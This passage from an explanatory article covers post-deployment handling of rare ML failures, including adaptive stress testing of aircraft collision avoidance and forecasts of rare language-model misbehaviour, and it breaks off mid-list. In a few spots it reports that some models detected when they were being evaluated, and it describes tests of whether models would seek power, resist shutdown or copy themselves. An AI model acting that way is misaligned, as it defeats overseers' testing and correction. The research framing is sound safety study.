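# Adapting machine learning systems to rare events after deployment

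## Why testing before release misses rare events, and what can be changed afterwards

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers test such a system before release, usually on hundreds or thousands of inputs, and fix the faults they find. After release it may handle millions of inputs a day, and some of those will be unlike anything in the tests. Adapting to rare events after deployment means watching for failures, searching for more of them, and changing the system in response. Engineers can do this by hand over months, or the system can adjust itself within seconds.

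### Rare events, the long tail and black swans

A rare event is a situation or failure so improbable per use that ordinary testing is unlikely to include it. Engineers can still estimate its probability by counting failures over enough use. A black swan is a high-impact event outside prior experience, so nobody can reliably estimate its probability. More testing helps with rare events but does little against black swans, where the realistic options are to limit the damage and react quickly.

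The long tail consists of the many kinds of unusual situation that are each rare but together common. The standard illustration, stop signs, comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for making machine learning safer. Even something as seemingly simple as a stop sign can be hard for a self-driving car to recognise, because it may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. The car should also ignore some stop signs, such as one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one on an open gate, a shirt, the side of a bus or the raised arm of a toll booth. A large fleet meets some of these situations all the time, even though a single car may go years without meeting any particular one.

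Automated systems can also cause extreme events. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, in the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs overreacted to unusual market movements, their reactions amplified one another, and about a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one message in 200,000, on average. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^10,000, or about 5%, chance of producing at least one such answer. If users send a million messages a day after release, the chatbot will give about five dangerous answers a day.

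When a test shows no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To bound the chatbot's failure rate at 1 in 200,000, its developers need about 600,000 trials without a failure.

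| Prompts in the test | Chance of seeing a 1-in-200,000 failure | Upper bound if the test is clean | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 39% | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 200,000 | 63% | 1 in 67,000 | 15 |
| 600,000 | 95% | 1 in 200,000 | 5 |

A chatbot is unlikely to pass the test in the last row unless it fails much less often than once in 200,000 messages. One that fails at exactly that rate will usually show about three failures during the test, and has only a 1 in 20 chance of showing none. To have a 90% chance of showing none, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 5.7 million.

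The rule comes from medicine, where people made the same mistake. Surgeons had been recommending keyhole operations based on published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to such series. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a true risk of 0.4% to 12%.

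Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did similar calculations for eight widely used suites of AI safety tests, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. If a model produces harmful output once in 10,000 prompts, a suite of that size will find no harmful output 81% of the time. If the rate is one in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing the problem below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Tests of feasible size work for common failures but stop working when the failure rate falls to somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, depending on the budget.

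All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the test resembles real use. Both assumptions tend to be wrong in ways that make the results look better than they are. Test writers often create a few templates and vary the wording, so the answers within each family of similar prompts tend to be right or wrong together. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 600,000 prompts provide about as much information as 176,000 independent ones.

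The more serious problem is that test inputs may not resemble real use, which a larger sample can't fix. A test on one population of inputs puts no bound on the failure rate in another unless someone can justify a link between the two. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users, so the same prompts could still be a good match for what attackers send. To make tests more like real use, developers can try simulated deployment, which means running an unreleased model on realistic traffic.

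A better search can also reveal failures that a larger sample would miss. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur considers one adaptive attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list that test for a one-in-a-thousand failure and find none. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

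When a failure is rare enough, observing one provides far more evidence about its rate than a test run without any. For example, if a model might fail either once in 100,000 prompts or once in 200,000, the same paper's formula implies that 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds between the two rates by about a quarter of one percent, while a single failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. This is much of the reason to collect failures from live use, where they do occur.

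Tests before release also miss some of the conditions of live use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these tests take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs at different times, and that some models have detected when evaluators were testing them. They also report that validated methods for monitoring after release barely exist yet. In *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for responding to dangerous behaviour in released models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) add that the system itself changes after release. Users discover new ways to extend a model, such as connecting it to outside tools, and developers ship small updates that may never go through the full set of tests.

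### The response loop

The response to a failure follows a cycle that security teams developed for computer break-ins: detect, contain, diagnose, repair, verify, release and measure again. The older version of the cycle assumed that incidents were occasional and that recovery took a day or two. In NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that incidents are now frequent, that recovery often takes weeks or months, and that teams should often share lessons as soon as they learn them.

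The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the cycle to machine learning. For the chatbot, the cycle would run roughly as follows.

1. *Detect.* A monitor flags a dangerous answer, or a user complains.
2. *Contain.* Operators go back to the previous model, switch off the feature involved or put a person in the loop, before anyone knows the cause.
3. *Diagnose.* Engineers work out whether the fault is in the training data, the model, the surrounding infrastructure or the policy.
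4. *Repair.* They retrain or patch the model, or change something around it.
5. *Verify.* The changed system goes through a release gate, a set of tests it must pass before it replaces the current one.
6. *Release.* The new version goes to users, perhaps to a small share of them first.
7. *Measure again.* The team checks on live traffic that the failure has become rarer.

Checking that a fix corrects a known failure is easier than checking that it broke nothing else. Once engineers have an example of the failure, they can write hundreds of variations on it and test those directly, without waiting for one to turn up among 200,000 ordinary messages.

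The same arithmetic applies when the team measures again. At a million messages a day, 600,000 clean messages take a little over 14 hours to arrive, but how much they show depends on the monitor. If it detects only half of the dangerous answers, the team needs twice as many clean messages for the same bound. If it detects none, a week of clean messages doesn't establish any bound.

There is little public evidence on how well these responses work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They recorded what organisations did or promised to do, according to news articles. They did not study whether the organisations kept their promises or whether the responses reduced the harm.

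### What developers can change

Developers can change four things, which differ a good deal in speed and in how much else they disturb.

The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Retraining them can remove the cause of a failure, but it is difficult to do this without changing other behavior. In ordinary software, a programmer can often correct one faulty line. Hendrycks and colleagues note that learned models have no such separable parts, which makes errors hard to locate and short patches ineffective.

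A *safeguard classifier* is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Developers can retrain it without changing the main model, but an update can still do damage. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes past updates to security products that blocked so much legitimate activity that they broke customers' systems. To limit this risk, the system in the paper releases fixed patterns that match a known attack quickly, but holds learned detection models back for further validation. It also runs old and new versions side by side so that customers can return to the old one.

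A *threshold* is the score at which a classifier blocks a message or a system hands a case to a person. Operators can change it, or undo the change, in moments. Lowering it catches more failures but also flags more harmless cases, and no threshold can separate two inputs that the classifier gives the same score.

The *operating scope* is the set of places, conditions and tasks in which a system is allowed to act. Developers can narrow it without understanding the fault, so this is a natural first step in containment. The options that O'Brien and colleagues list include blocking certain users, limiting how often they can use a model, forbidding high-stakes uses and, in the extreme case, shutting the model down. Popchanovska and colleagues distinguish restrictions on what a system can do from restrictions on where people may use it. An example they give of the second kind is OpenAI's blocking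 of ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, after an order from the data protection authority. These restrictions reduce service, and the loss can be large for businesses that have come to depend on the model. Developers cannot restrict a model this way once its weights are public, because they no longer control access.

In practice people combine these changes. A robotaxi recall, for instance, can mean new driving software, a smaller operating area, or both.

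### The risks of a system that changes

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that training cannot anticipate everything, and called for models that adapt to an evolving world and improve from novel experiences. They also called for defences against one of the main hazards of such adaptation, the poisoned data these models would encounter during deployment.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was built on and the inputs it now receives, and it is the usual reason to adapt a model. For example, a model trained on house prices in one city faces distribution shift when it receives listings from another. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, distinguishes this drift in the inputs from concept drift, where the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed, as when a crash halves the value of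 an identical house. Concept drift is harder to notice because someone has to find out the new right answers first.

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data. In experiments in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), language models trained on a sequence of tasks gained specialist knowledge but got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension. The size of the loss varies a lot, and earlier findings collected in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) include drops of about 2% and about 10% on the same test of general knowledge. A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *MSSR* (2026) describes replay as particularly practical for large language models because it changes only the data.

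A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's outputs influence the data later used to change it. If a hiring tool rejects a certain kind of applicant, there will be no data on how those applicants would have done the job, so retraining the tool on the people it selected confirms its bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which explicitly mentions this risk for systems that keep learning after deployment.

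*Data poisoning* means planting data in a system's training set so that the system learns what the attacker wants. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of fake reviews that teach a model to favour certain products. A system that learns from live traffic is more exposed than one with a fixed training set, because anyone who can use it can add to its training data.

A fixed system cannot learn from a new event and will repeat the same failure whenever the event recurs, but once it is updated, it is no longer the system that its developers tested. Better engineering can reduce this tension but probably not remove it. Strictly, the count of clean trials should return to zero with every update. In practice, developers assume that most of the old behaviour has survived and use the release gate to look for regressions, which are faults that an update introduces into behaviour that worked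 before. But a gate of 10,000 tests has only a 5% chance of catching a one-in-200,000 regression, the same chance that the original test had of catching the original failure. If the system is updated every week, developers risk missing such a regression every week.

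## Searching for the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing of aircraft collision avoidance

A release gate that chooses its tests at random will rarely hit a one-in-200,000 fault. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead. In a simulator, a learning algorithm disturbs the surroundings of the system under test, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses the result to choose better disturbances on the next run. The goal is to find the most likely failure, because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. For example, no self-driving car can avoid an oncoming car that swerves into its lane at the last moment, so engineers learn little from a test that keeps producing that crash.

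*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the method and reports its best-known use, on an aircraft collision avoidance system called ACAS X. The tests used prototypes, before the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to the older TCAS system. The developers of ACAS X computed its logic by optimisation over a probabilistic model of encounters rather than training it on data, so only the tester learned. Because the tester treats the system as a black box, the same method also works on learned systems.

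### The reward and why it finds the likeliest failure

A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.

In adaptive stress testing, the state is the whole simulated situation, including the system under test. The action is a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pilot's turn. A model of the environment gives the probability p(x | s) of disturbance x in state s. A run ends when the system fails or time runs out. The algorithm collects rewards as follows.

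- At every step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. This is zero for a certain event and more negative the less likely the disturbance.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, for instance the distance between two aircraft at their closest.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a constant that is zero or more, so there is no penalty.

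With the constant set to zero, a run that ends in failure after n disturbances has the total reward

log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + log p(xₙ | sₙ) = log [p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)].

The product in brackets is the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances from the given starting point. A logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the failing run with the highest sum is also the most probable one. (Many disturbances vary continuously, in which case p is a probability density, but the ranking works in the same way.)

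The miss-distance penalty makes a harmless run score worse than a failing one, provided the penalty is large compared with the log-probabilities. It also distinguishes near misses from wide ones, so the algorithm can learn before it has found any failure.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other for five seconds. Each second, one pilot holds course with probability 0.9, turns gently towards the other aircraft with probability 0.0999, or dives at it with probability 0.0001. One dive or three gentle turns are enough to cause a near-collision.

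| What the pilot does | Probability of the path | Sum of log-probabilities | Miss penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course throughout, missing by 800 feet | 0.59 | −0.53 | −800 | −800.53 |
| Dives once, holds course for four seconds | 0.9⁴ × 0.0001 = 0.000066 | −9.63 | 0 | −9.63 |
| Turns gently three times, holds course twice | 0.9² × 0.0999³ = 0.00081 | −7.12 | 0 | −7.12 |

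The method selects the three gentle turns, which are about 12 times as likely as the dive. If a near-collision took five gentle turns, their probability would fall to 0.00001 and their total to −11.51, so the method would select the dive instead. It does not automatically favor many small disturbances over one large one.

### How the search runs

The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the algorithm could not observe the full state of a simulation or return to a saved one. Lee and colleagues instead had the algorithm choose seeds, the numbers that determine the simulator's random draws, rather than the disturbances themselves. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the algorithm can return to any earlier point by replaying the list up to there, and engineers can replay a failure afterwards.

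They searched over seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. At each point in the tree it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward found beyond that branch, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has seldom tried, which stops it from settling too early on the first promising one. Because the supply of seeds is practically endless, the search opens a new branch only once the visits to a point have outgrown the seeds tried there. When it leaves the known part of the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the way. It also keeps a record of the best run so far.

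### What it found in ACAS X

ACAS X watches nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Starting positions for two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model built on radar records of US airspace, weighted towards encounters likely to end badly. Three-aircraft encounters started with the aircraft on a circle, all heading for its centre.

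The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The search therefore controlled only how the pilots flew on their own initiative.

| Search | Encounters | Simulated runs per encounter | Near-collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | In 25 encounters |
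| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 paths, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 paths, from 22 encounters |

The 18% in the first row is the search's success rate and does not measure how often ACAS X fails in flight. The other 82 encounters are not proof of safety either, since the search may have missed a failure. Given the same computing time on the same laptop, random sampling found no near-collisions at any of the budgets tried.

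Several of the two-aircraft failures resulted from timing. In one, ACAS X issues a climb instruction, but the aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacts. The pilot then starts climbing from below the other aircraft, and a later reversal of the instruction can't resolve the conflict in time. Other failures involved pilots who manoeuvred against an instruction before obeying it, very fast turns or climbs, and an aircraft in level flight that suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Most had more than one cause, and many were so contrived that pilots would hardly ever produce them. The designers could make ACAS X respond earlier to sudden manoeuvres, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts.

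The three-aircraft search found a clearer fault. Aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In rare cases all three receive contradictory messages, and the system gives them all the same climb rate to follow, so they keep closing without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The search found it without being directed to it, which is good evidence that the method works. The paper doesn't report repeating the search after a fix.

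To compare the system with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel from the same seeds, one with each system. They rewarded the algorithm for making one system fail while the other kept the aircraft apart. This differential version can also search directly for regressions by comparing an update with its predecessor.

ACAS X tended to do worse than TCAS when aircraft were climbing or descending very fast, often while turning. It alerts later than TCAS in some of these encounters, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react. TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one encounter, its instructions and the pilots' delayed responses were out of sync, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near-collision.

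The path counts, 39 against 28, favour ACAS X, but a single encounter can produce up to ten paths, so the encounter counts, 22 against 10, are probably the better comparison. Large random simulations also favour ACAS X. In about six million encounters, near-collisions fell from 2.18 to 1.74 per 10,000 with ACAS X, and on another set of encounters alerts fell by half. The development team received the findings, which became part of the case for certification.

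### Driving, and failures that teach nothing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The tester controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. It received a penalty of 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian, and no penalty for a collision.

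They also tried deep reinforcement learning, a search algorithm in which a neural network learns which disturbance to apply in each situation. It found a more likely collision than tree search did in all three scenarios. In two of them it used less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search used (for example, 800,000 against 491 million), and in the third it used 43%.

In two of the three scenarios, though, the pedestrian was to blame. Only the third exposed a fault in the car, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The basic reward does not distinguish useful collisions from unavoidable ones. The search also tends to find the same failure repeatedly, because small variations on the best answer score almost as well.

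*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, by Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), changes the reward to deal with both problems. To assign blame, it uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. The car had done nothing wrong in most of the collisions found with the ordinary reward, but it had broken the rules in all of those found with the new one, in most cases for over a quarter of the run. The rules' assumptions about braking and reaction time affect which collisions the search will report.

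To discourage repetition, Corso and colleagues add a reward for failures unlike those already found. They measure how much two paths differ by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. The ordinary search had kept returning to one scene, in which a car stops well before the crossing and a pedestrian walks up to it. With the modified rewards, the search found a wider range of failures. However, it no longer looks only for the most likely failure, and someone has to decide how much weight to give variety.

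### Costly simulators

A search may need thousands of runs, and a realistic simulator that includes the car's full software is slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer therefore search a crude simulator first and use the failures they find to guide the search in the realistic one. They start a run in the realistic simulator just before the point of collision in the crude one, train the algorithm to produce a collision from there, and then move the starting point back step by step.

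If five consecutive moves produce no collision, the researchers discard the failure as an artefact of the crude simulator. Many artefacts appear early, when the runs are still short, so rejecting them takes little computation.

In three case studies, this method needed between 6.1% and 44.1% of the realistic steps that a direct search needed. In one case it used 2,750 realistic steps instead of 44,800, but also 112,000 crude ones, so it saves time only if a crude step takes less than about three-eighths as long as a realistic one. Leaving out a slow perception system would usually make crude steps much faster than that.

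### Dependence on the assumed probabilities

The search ranks failures by the probabilities that engineers supply, so errors in those probabilities can make it badly wrong about which failure matters most. In the worked example, the model treats each second as independent of the last, which gives the three gentle turns a probability of about 0.001. If a real pilot who has begun to turn keeps turning with probability 0.8, the probability is instead 0.0999 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.064.

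The published models have gaps of this kind. The simulated pedestrians at the crossing hold their course on average, whatever the car does. Lee and colleagues think sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model implies, partly because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before its first instruction, and the simulator omitted those warnings.

This has only a partial answer. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, note that engineers can recalculate the results under a different model of the environment, but they do not explore this idea in depth. Recalculation also cannot reveal a kind of failure that the original runs never reached. For ACAS X, the researchers themselves reviewed the failures and judged how plausible each one was, which is probably still necessary.

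### The likeliest failure and the total risk

Even with a perfect model, the probability of the most likely path to failure can be much lower than the total probability of failure, because other paths also lead to failure. In the worked example, the three gentle turns can fall in any three of the five seconds, which gives ten paths. Each has a probability of about 0.0008, for a total of about 0.008. When disturbances vary continuously over 50 steps, there are infinitely many nearly identical paths.

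Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each example, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision. Lipkis and Agogino warn that such numbers have no useful meaning on their own, though readers can easily take them as a sign of exceptionally low risk.

Their remedy, importance resampling, is to run many simulations with disturbances centred on a failure that the search has found, and then to correct for having made failures artificially common. If p(x) is the true probability of a run and q(x) its probability under the altered disturbances, the estimated risk from n runs is

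(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

A failure that the altered simulator produces a thousand times too often thus counts for a thousandth.

A test of this method used a toy problem in which gusts push a landing aircraft sideways and the aircraft does not correct its course. The exact probability of missing the runway was 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so random testing would take more than a trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure. After 25,000 training runs and ten million resampled ones, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low.

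That is impressive for such a rare event, but the standard error was 1.38 × 10⁻¹³, so an interval of three standard errors includes zero. Longer runs make the estimates worse. Until it has finished learning, a search consistently underestimates the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Planners built on language models

Some researchers now use language models as planners that choose a vehicle's next move from a written description of the scene. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive stress testing to three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) driving on a simulated highway.

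The experiment froze the traffic at one moment and used tree search to alter the description given to the model. The search could add noise, shuffle the details, remove the worked examples, switch between a cautious and an aggressive instruction, or remove up to three of the four kinds of sensor reading. These changes give 240 combinations, and for each one the model was asked five times what to do.

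The reward also changed to measure how much each alteration increased disagreement among the five answers or, in another version, how badly the chosen actions would turn out. It did not account for how likely each alteration was, so the results are not the most likely failures. Chakraborty and colleagues note that engineers could add a penalty for losing a sensor that rarely breaks.

The models were unstable. When the search covered the whole space, Llama gave more than two different answers in about 60% of the combinations, Dolphin in a little over 50% and Qwen in 24%. These models are far smaller than current ones, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best planners.

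In a search limited to about 60 combinations, 45% to 47% were unstable, compared with 46% in the full search. A random choice of 60 combinations should contain about the same share, so the search added little on this measure, although the paper takes the result as a sign of efficiency. Testing all 240 combinations in 20 scenes takes 24,000 model calls, which the paper estimates would cost upwards of $100, so it may be simpler to test them all.

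The stored results were somewhat useful as a warning system. For each new traffic scene, the researchers found the most similar one they had tested and used it to predict whether the model would be unstable. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen unstable moment ranked above a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing would score 50%. With the full search, the score was 85% for Qwen, 63% for Llama and 56% for Dolphin. The method worked best for the model that was least often unstable. Because it has only 20 stored scenes, it is also of little use when the traffic looks unlike any of them.

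Other recent work uses parts of the idea. *ICR-Drive* (2026) keeps the driving environment fixed and rewords the instructions given to a language-driven car. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to write test questions for language models, focusing on areas where failures recur while still exploring neglected ones. Its score depends on the failure rate and doesn't account for how often users would ask such questions, so it also doesn't target the most likely failures.

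### Training on the failures found

Engineers can use the failures to improve the system, either by hand, as the ACAS X team did, or automatically. *PlannerForge* (2026) describes language-model agents that generate driving scenarios, run a motion planner through them and then adjust how the planner scores possible routes. Over 400 trials, the planner's success rate rose from 50.4% to 70.2% and its collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4%.

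Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, retrained the driving model itself. They first trained it in random scenarios to follow another car at a safe distance. They then used 8,192 simulated runs to search for dangerous scenarios, added the ones they found to a library, and retrained the model on an equal mix of library and random scenarios. Newer library scenarios appeared more often than older ones. They did three rounds of searching and retraining, and repeated the whole experiment with several search methods. These methods had the same purpose as adaptive stress testing but were different techniques.

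Collisions in ordinary random scenarios fell with each round. The researchers then repeated the search for dangerous situations against the retrained models and picked 1,000 in which the cars came within five seconds of colliding.

| Search method used for retraining | Average collisions in 1,000 dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|
| Regular grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 |
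| Cross-entropy search | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

The best method, adaptive multilevel splitting, approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It keeps the runs that came closest to a collision, tries variations of them, and repeats. The model retrained on the scenarios it found had less than a sixth as many collisions as the one retrained on random samples, so the quality of the search mattered a great deal. Even so, a simple rule-based driver had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenarios, although it left smaller safety margins on average.

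A fresh search still found failures after three rounds of retraining. Dagdanov and colleagues do not report how the earlier versions handled these scenarios, so some of the collisions may reflect old weaknesses that the first searches missed, and others may reflect regressions caused by the retraining. A differential search comparing each new version with the previous one would help tell them apart.

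## Forecasting rare misbehaviour in language models

Adaptive stress testing needs a simulator and an estimate of how likely each disturbance is. For a chatbot, the disturbances are users' messages, and nobody has a good probability model of what millions of people will type. Developers do have samples, such as test queries and records of past conversations. Two recent methods use these samples before release to estimate failures that a small test would not show. One measures how close each query comes to causing a failure and extrapolates to much larger numbers of queries. The other replays real conversations with the new model and counts the failures.

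### Elicitation probability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 99 refusals and then a dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows a particular behaviour:

p(x) = the probability that an answer to query x shows the behaviour.

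An ordinary test runs each query once and records a pass or a fail. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion will both nearly always pass. Measuring the probabilities distinguishes them before either has failed.

If the behaviour is producing an exact sentence, researchers can calculate p(x) in a single run by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. For a broader behaviour, such as giving any useful instructions for making a poison, they have to sample many answers and count how many show it. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries produces as many answers as asking 100,000 queries once each, so the method saves much less computing in this case.

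### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Much of the risk at scale comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of only three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies after they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

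The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution shrinks exponentially. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The worst of n queries should score at about the level that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n and solving gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) converts the score back into a probability. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then put in a larger n.

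Suppose that developers test 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.001, the tenth highest is 0.0001, and the ten highest scores lie on a straight line. One query in 1,000 reaches the first level and one in 100 reaches the second, so a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. The logarithm of the worst query's probability then shrinks in magnitude by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

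| Number of queries | Base-10 logarithm of the worst query's probability | Worst query's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 0.054 |

The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the harmful answer about once in 50 attempts, even though asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would very probably not have produced it at all.

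The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest probability in the test were 0.002 instead of 0.001, a line through that point and the tenth highest would give 0.059 for 100,000 queries, almost three times as high. Fitting all ten points reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The same curve gives the chance of at least one failure when users ask n queries once each, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be close to 1 even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure.

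### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each substance and measured how two Claude models and their base versions responded. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries and the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, whereas the method uses only the highest ten.

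| Quantity forecast | Average error of the Gumbel method, in powers of ten | Average error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities in this test were tiny because they were for exact sentences, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the comparison method, so it tends to overestimate the risk.

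A smaller test was closer to what developers need to know. It counted any answer containing a key term for the substance as a success and measured the probabilities by repeated sampling. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The researchers also tried the method on ordinary instructions that give a model a job, such as health assistant. They generated 100,000 of these and asked the model multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when developers most need a forecast.

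The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Real deployments can involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue that far, but checking would have required generating millions or billions of queries. They also suggest using the method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic to warn when a model is close to failing.

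### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a five-step method that needs no such curve.

1. *Sample.* Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. *Regenerate.* Have the new model write the next reply.
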